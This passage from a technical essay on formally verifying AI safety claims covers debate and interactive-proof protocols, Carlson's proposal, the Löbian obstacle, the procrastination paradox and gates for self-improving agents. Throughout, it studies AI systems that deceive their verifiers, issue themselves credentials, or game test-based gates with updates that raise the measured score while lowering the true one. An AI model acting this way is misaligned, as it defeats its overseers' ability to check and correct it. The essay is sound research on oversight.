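Later work on debate has mostly tried to weaken the assumption that debaters can compute anything. In the original scheme, an honest debater might have to simulate exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that need only polynomially many steps, even for systems that behave randomly.

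The harder problem is obfuscated arguments, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater presents an argument with a great many steps, at least one of them wrong, and the honest debater can't find the mistake in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed a protocol that avoids this problem for arguments whose conclusions don't depend too heavily on small errors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of arguments with stronger guarantees. Their protocol works for each question rather than on average over many questions, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

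In an example of their protocol, Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it, and she claims that two-thirds do. If her conclusion is false, at most half do, so she has misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of the papers she cited at random, and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misrepresented one. If she had instead claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she then loses.

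Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. If the debate goes through d levels of sub-claims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, five levels produce about 9.5 billion sub-claims at the bottom, but Bob's chance of catching a lie in each debate is still at least 1 in 1,024. Over about 5,000 debates, he would catch Alice lying with a probability above 99%.

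A never-claim is as sensitive as a claim can be, because a single bad input makes it false. Suppose Alice defends "none of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible codes of 1,000 tokens leads to a credential" by repeatedly dividing the codes in half. Each division has a sensitivity of only 2, but if exactly one code is bad and Bob doesn't know which, his chance of reaching it after 1,000 divisions is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If he does know, he wins at once. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs if it treats the judge as a black box, using the judge's verdicts but no knowledge of how the judge reaches them.

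Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid the second debater but face the same difficulty. Their verifier can check a computation that relies on human judgment if the result would stay the same even when a small fraction ε of the judgments were wrong. In one of their protocols, the verifier needs to check only about 1/ε judgments, or roughly 100 if ε is 1%. The claim "No message ever flatters an administrator" fails this condition, because changing one judgment can change the answer. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can cover all computations that use a black box. Roughly, if the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check every answer.

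They do have a protocol for some results that depend on every answer, but it requires the black box to be a low-degree polynomial. Human judgment is unlikely to have that form.

### Entangled provers

Quantum entanglement offers a way around these limits in theory, but not one an evaluator can use. Ji and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any Σ₁ claim, including that a program halts, by questioning two provers who can't communicate but share entanglement. *Nonlocal Games, Compression Theorems, and the Arithmetical Hierarchy* (Mousavi, Nezhadi and Yuen, 2021) shows that deciding whether such provers can win a given game with probability exactly 1, or come arbitrarily close, is Π₂-complete. This doesn't help in practice, because no number of games can distinguish a winning probability of exactly 1 from one slightly below it. *MIPco=coRE* (Lin, 2025) proves that under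 a more general mathematical model of entanglement, the verifier can check exactly the Π₁ claims, which include every never-claim. This doesn't contradict the result about one prover, because the winning strategies may be infinite objects that no computer can list. An evaluator can't use the result for the same reason: the provers need unlimited computing power. Nobody knows, either, whether the more general kind of entanglement exists in nature. With the ordinary kind, the verifier can check only Σ₁ claims, which a single prover can establish by sending a number of steps, although checking them may take longer.

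### Carlson's proposal

Carlson wants to use interactive proofs to show that AI systems far more capable than people are safe, with an error probability as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each generation of systems would also check the next. Carlson works out in some detail two properties that the provers might prove.

An interactive proof can check whether anybody has tampered with a system's "behaviour control system", the part that determines which actions it may take. The verifier compares the system's copy with a reference copy. Both copies must be read-once branching programs, which are flow charts of yes-or-no tests in which no path repeats a test. Each chart with m tests corresponds to a polynomial in m variables. If two charts give different answers on any input, their polynomials take different values at least two-thirds of the time when evaluated at random numbers from a field with at least 3m elements.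 Repeating the comparison with new random numbers reduces the chance of missing a difference.

Whether the two copies of the chart are equivalent is decidable, because a chart has only 2ᵐ possible inputs. But in Carlson's version of the protocol, the prover calculates the two values to be compared, and a dishonest prover could report the same number twice. The verifier should calculate them herself, which is quick but leaves the prover with nothing to do. Even a perfect comparison shows only that the copies are equivalent, so the system's copy would still permit anything dangerous that the reference copy permits.

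The second property is whether a behaviour follows from a given set of axioms and rules. Carlson assigns a prime number to each axiom and rule and represents a behaviour by the product of the primes used to derive it. The verifier picks behaviours at random, and the prover supplies a derivation of each one or reports that it has none. Checking one derivation is again decidable.

Multiplication loses the order of the factors. Carlson acknowledges this and considers it irrelevant to the test. But if "obtain approval" is 2 and "act" is 3, then acting after approval and acting before it are both encoded as 6, and an evaluator may care about that difference.

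The small error probability also applies only to the behaviours the verifier tests. If one code out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ makes an agent issue itself a credential, 2¹⁰⁰ random tests would find it with probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, even if every test were perfect. The claim that all of a system's behaviours are permitted on every input would be Π₁ or higher, and Carlson doesn't provide a protocol for it. Carlson also concedes that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely and that the field has no precise definition of safety.

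### The form a claim needs

Carlson says that before an interactive proof can be used, someone has to identify a property, find or invent a protocol for it, and represent the property in a form to which the protocol applies. The last condition is the hardest to meet for claims about goals.

The representation needs a description of the system that is running, because a proof about a different version is no use. It also needs an event that someone can recognise in a finite record and a stated range for every quantifier. If all the ranges are bounded and the event has a formula, the method with random numbers applies, as long as the prover can compute the sums. If recognising the event takes human judgment, the conclusion must not depend on any single judgment, so "never" usually has to become a weaker claim, such as "in at most 1% of cases", with some margin.

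If inputs or time are unlimited, an interactive proof can establish a claim only if the claim says that some finite object exists. "This system can be led to issue itself a credential" has that form, but "this system never issues itself a credential" doesn't, so the prover has to defend a stronger claim instead, such as "there is a ZFC proof of at most a billion symbols that this system never issues itself a credential". A verifier can check that claim with a suitable protocol. If the prover fails to establish it, the verifier still doesn't know whether the system is safe.

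## Why is "never" easier to believe and to trust than "eventually"?

A verifier who has neither a proof nor a counterexample may still need to form an opinion about a claim, or to decide whether a system can build its own replacement. Neither judgment can wait until the future is over. "Never" is easier to handle than "eventually" in both cases, but for different reasons.

### Guesses that settle down

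A tester who guesses "safe" until a violation appears changes the guess at most once. This is a simple case of learning in the limit, which Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam both studied in 1965. A learner guesses again after each piece of evidence and succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the right answer.

A single "eventually" is just as easy, because the learner can guess "no" until the event happens. The difficulty starts with "always eventually". Suppose an agent is supposed to keep sending reports forever, with no limit on the gap between them. Each day the learner sees whether a report came and guesses "yes" (there will always be another report) or "no". For any rule that a computer could use to make these guesses, we can write an agent that defeats it:

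1. The agent reports every day until the learner guesses "yes".
2. It then sends nothing until the learner guesses "no".
3. It goes back to the first step.

The agent never reports again if the learner settles on "yes", and reports every day if the learner settles on "no". Otherwise, the learner never settles on an answer. Reading the agent's code doesn't help the learner, because the agent can run the learner's rule on a copy of its own code and predict the learner's next guess. The same trick fails against a "never" claim, such as "the agent never issues itself a credential", because the agent can't undo a violation.

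A learner can meet a weaker standard by guessing "yes" on days with a report and "no" on all other days. It guesses "yes" infinitely often if and only if the claim is true, but it may keep changing its guess forever.

Using probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. Gong et al. (2021) discuss a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1953 about Bayesians, who start with a probability for every hypothesis and update it as data arrive. The probability of a hypothesis converges to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which the Bayesian initially gave probability 0. This holds for "always eventually" hypotheses too. But an agent written to defeat a particular Bayesian produces one of the exceptional sequences, so the Bayesian gave probability 0 to meeting such an agent. If a computer can work out the Bayesian's guesses, that agent is an ordinary program.

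### What certainty about "never" costs

In July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a theorem about reasoners who assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic, which include statements about what programs do. They did this at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released their report the following year. One version of the theorem concerns a reasoner who meets three conditions:

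- For each statement φ, a computer produces a series of estimates g(φ, 1), g(φ, 2), and so on, which converges to a final probability.
- The final probabilities are coherent. Everything provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic has probability 1, and the probabilities of statements that exclude each other add up.
- Every true Π₁ statement has a final probability of 1.

Any reasoner who meets all three conditions gives a final probability of 0 to some true Π₂ statement, even though the last condition sounds reasonable for someone who has seen a never-claim hold in case after case.

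The first condition requires only estimates because exact values can't be computed. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no computer can calculate coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic. If a computer could, it could also go through the statements in order and accept each one or its denial, always keeping the joint probability of the accepted statements above zero. This would produce a complete and consistent set of answers that agrees with the axioms, and it follows from Gödel's work that no computer can produce one.

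To prove the theorem, we first show that every false Π₂ statement gets probability 0. Suppose that "every request eventually gets a reply" is false because request 17 never gets one. Then "request 17 never gets a reply" is a true Π₁ statement, so it has probability 1. The statement about all requests contradicts it, so that statement has probability 0.

Now let φ be the statement

∀k ∀N ∃n (n > N and g(φ, n) < 1/k)

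where k ranges over the positive whole numbers. A statement can refer to itself in this way by a technique of Gödel's. Since the estimates converge, φ is true exactly when its own final probability is 0. If φ were false, it would be a false Π₂ statement and have probability 0, which would make it true. So φ is true, and its final probability is 0.

MIRI's *New report* announces the theorem with a slightly weaker conclusion, that some short true Π₂ statements get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. A comment on *Some MIRI workshop stuff* gives the version with probability 0.

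For any particular k and N, a suitable n exists, and pointing to it proves that instance of φ. The reasoner therefore gives probability 1 to every instance, and to any finite number of instances together, yet is certain that they don't all hold.

Gaifman's condition would forbid this. It requires the probability of "for all n, ψ(n)" to equal the limit, as k grows, of the probability that the first k instances all hold. When a machine can check ψ, the condition makes the reasoner certain of true never-claims, as in Sawin and Demski's third condition. Mercier and colleagues show that a coherent reasoner who follows Gaifman's condition for every statement must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of those truths, so these probabilities lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

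### How much should this worry us?

The statement φ concerns the reasoner's own estimates, so the theorem doesn't show that the reasoner will disbelieve any claim we care about. The reasoner still assigns probability 1 to a provable Π₂ claim, as when a ranking function proves that an agent always finishes its jobs.

A reasoner can also avoid the result by giving up certainty about some never-claims. Mercier and colleagues construct coherent probabilities by going through all statements in order and accepting each one unless the axioms and the statements already accepted refute it. Accepted statements get probability 1 and the rest get 0. Different starting assumptions give different probabilities, and we can take their weighted average.

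If we average over infinitely many starting points, one for each statement consistent with the axioms, every true statement keeps a probability above zero. But a true never-claim without a proof can't reach probability 1, because its denial is also consistent with the axioms and so keeps some probability. This seems less harmful than giving a true statement probability 0, which a Bayesian can't correct by updating on any evidence that had a positive probability. A reasoner who gives a never-claim a probability of 0.999 can still act on it.

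*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposes a standard for reasoners called uniform coherence. A comment there points out that the theorem applies to this standard, so uniform coherence is probably not quite what we want.

Convergence is also harder to guarantee than it looks. According to *An untrollable mathematician*, someone who chooses the order in which a computable Bayesian learns provable statements can drive its beliefs up and down as often as they like, while telling it only the truth. The post then describes a reasoner whose beliefs do settle. Mercier and colleagues say of their own construction that even convergent estimates may be of little use, because we never know how close an estimate is to its limit, or whether it is too high or too low.

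### Approving a successor by proof

A system trying to replace itself with a more capable version can't work out everything its successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as capable. But it can read the successor's code and try to prove something general about it.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with a known fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action with a proof that the action's expected result is at least as good as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback.

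This design is sensible because the agent either uses the fallback or does something provably as good, and we believe that what it can prove is true. To approve a successor with the same design, the agent needs the same argument, so it has to prove that if its successor proves an action is good, then the action is good.

An agent can't prove that everything its successor proves is true if both use the same consistent theory. Löb's theorem (1955) states that such a theory can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can already prove A. If A is "0 = 1", that sentence amounts to the theory's own consistency. So an agent that reasons in ZFC can't rely on such a proof to approve a successor that reasons in ZFC, even if the successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

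It also affects ordinary delegation. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine whose assistant searches for proofs in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine learns only that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line before it can conclude A, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

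We could let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A, but this doesn't always work for a never-claim. The machine may be able to prove "for every n, A(n) is provable" without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". For example, let A(n) mean "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". For each n, either a finite check establishes A(n), or n does encode such a proof and the system proves everything, including A(n). The machine can follow this argument and conclude that every A(n) is provable. But "for every n, A(n)" means that the machine's own system is consistent, which it can't prove.

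### Nobody presses the button

It is tempting to add an axiom that the successor's theorems are true. Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show what goes wrong. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the task to an identical successor. It presses unless it can prove that the button will get pressed anyway. Suppose it trusts its successor's proofs. It can then reason as follows:

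1. If I don't press the button now, my successor will either press it or find a proof that somebody will press it later.
2. If my successor presses it, the goal is achieved.
3. If my successor finds a proof, then somebody will press it later, because whatever my successor proves is true.
4. The button therefore gets pressed either way, and I don't need to press it now.

Every successor is in the same position and reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Each agent has proved a false theorem, that somebody will press the button later.

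The argument lacks anything like a ranking function, a number that falls each time an agent leaves the task to the next. Fallenstein and Soares describe a partial solution that supplies one. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ add the axiom that everything Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The agents can therefore put off pressing the button only seven times, but this also limits them to seven rewrites of themselves.

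An agent that uses ZFC without an extra axiom can't complete step 3, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC. Any method that removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Now and later, or now or later

"The button gets pressed eventually" means that somebody presses it now or later, so each agent can leave the work to the ones that follow. "Nothing bad ever happens" means that nothing bad happens now and nothing bad happens later, so each agent has to do its own part, because no successor can make up for an earlier violation. If this second claim is false, there is a first violation, and the agent that committed it acted on a false proof about its own step.

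Trusting a successor's proofs of never-claims also requires a weaker assumption than trusting all its proofs, because it is enough to believe that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the theory proves that the system never issues itself a credential, but the system does issue itself one. The theory can then also prove that this violation occurred, so it is inconsistent.

A consistent theory can still prove a false "eventually" claim. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom "a search for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually succeed". The new theory proves that the search will succeed, which is false because ZFC contains no contradiction to find.

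This difference allows an unlimited chain of successors. Fallenstein and Soares report Fallenstein's earlier result that there is an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … that prove only true statements, where each theory proves that all the Π₁ theorems of the next are true. An agent that uses T₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on. Their example of a suitable goal is that, for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t.

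No such chain can work for "eventually". If each theory also proved that the next theory's "eventually" theorems were true, every agent could use the four steps above to prove that somebody would press the button later. Nobody would press it, so the theories would have proved something false. "Somebody presses the button" is only Σ₁ and is easy for a learner, which can wait to see whether it happens, but the agent has to decide beforehand whether to rely on it.

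Weaver instead weakens what the machine concludes. He adds a predicate, "assertible", with rules that allow a step from A to "A is assertible" but not, in general, back again. The new system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, so a machine allowed to act on "A is assertible" can use its assistant's results without checking them. Weaver also proves that if the axioms of the original system are true, the new system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible. "Somebody will press the button" is a statement of arithmetic if the agents are programs, so if it is false, it can't give an agent permission to wait. But the machine's conclusion gets weaker with each hand-over. If the assistant proves only that A is assertible, the machine can conclude only that it is assertible that A is assertible, and a longer chain of assistants adds more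 layers.

### Giving "eventually" the form of "never"

An agent that has only never-goals may do nothing. We can make it useful without bringing back the paradox by restating positive goals so that any failure shows up in a finite record.

The simplest way is to set a deadline. If the agents must press the button by step 100, the agent at step 99 can safely leave it to its successor, but the agent at step 100 has no successor to leave it to. We can also let the agents choose the deadline themselves, as long as they must choose it within, say, the first ten steps.

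Discounting, which acts as a soft horizon, also works. Suppose each step t has a reward uₜ between 0 and 1 and a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. Fallenstein and Soares show that "action a is worth at least as much as fallback f" is equivalent to

∀T ∀T′ (Σ_{t≤T} γₜuₜ(a) + Σ_{t>T} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t≤T′} γₜuₜ(f))

The left side is what a has earned by step T plus the most it could still earn. The right side is what f has earned by step T′. If the rewards, the weights and the sum of all the weights are computable fractions, a machine can check each pair T and T′, so the comparison over all pairs is Π₁. Each agent in an endless chain can then accept its successor's proofs of such comparisons.

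Suppose pressing the button earns a single reward of 1 and each step of delay reduces its value by 1%. Pressing it now is worth 1, and leaving it to a successor is worth at most 0.99. The claim that waiting is at least as good as pressing is false, so an agent whose theory proves only truths cannot prove it and presses the button immediately.

Discounting is one way to make a goal continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. "The button gets pressed eventually" isn't continuous, because after any number of steps without a press, the goal may still be achieved or fail completely. A drawback of continuity is that someone who wants a civilisation to flourish forever has to accept that some finite period of flourishing would be almost as good.

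The paradox can arise even on a machine that will eventually break down. If the agents can't prove when it will stop, each can leave the button to the next until it does. Fallenstein and Soares note that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities instead of formal proofs to get around the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same problem.

A further difficulty affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that a rewrite is better than carrying on as they are. Fallenstein and Soares argue that such a machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If it carries on, it will still accept any rewrite that it later proves better. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the machine can't rule out that it would then accept the best possible policy by luck.

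### Gates that use tests instead of proofs

Most current self-improving agents use a gate, such as a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer, to decide whether to accept an update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. Their proof uses an update that performs well only if the gate rejects it, much like the program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts. They say this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

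Their result about searching shows that an easier task is also impossible in general. The gate only has to pick out one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, instead of judging every proposal, and it may read the code of the program that writes the list. The first proposal can be a program that performs well only if the gate doesn't pick it, and all the others can be copies of the current agent. If the gate picks the first proposal, that proposal fails, and if it doesn't, the gate misses the only improvement.

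If the gate scores a limited number of proposals by running each for a limited time, the guarantees return but apply only to that limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise this score and lower the true score. For example, each new version might finish one more task within the time limit and issue itself one more credential afterwards. A gate that required a proof of the unlimited "never" claim for each version would reject the first update.
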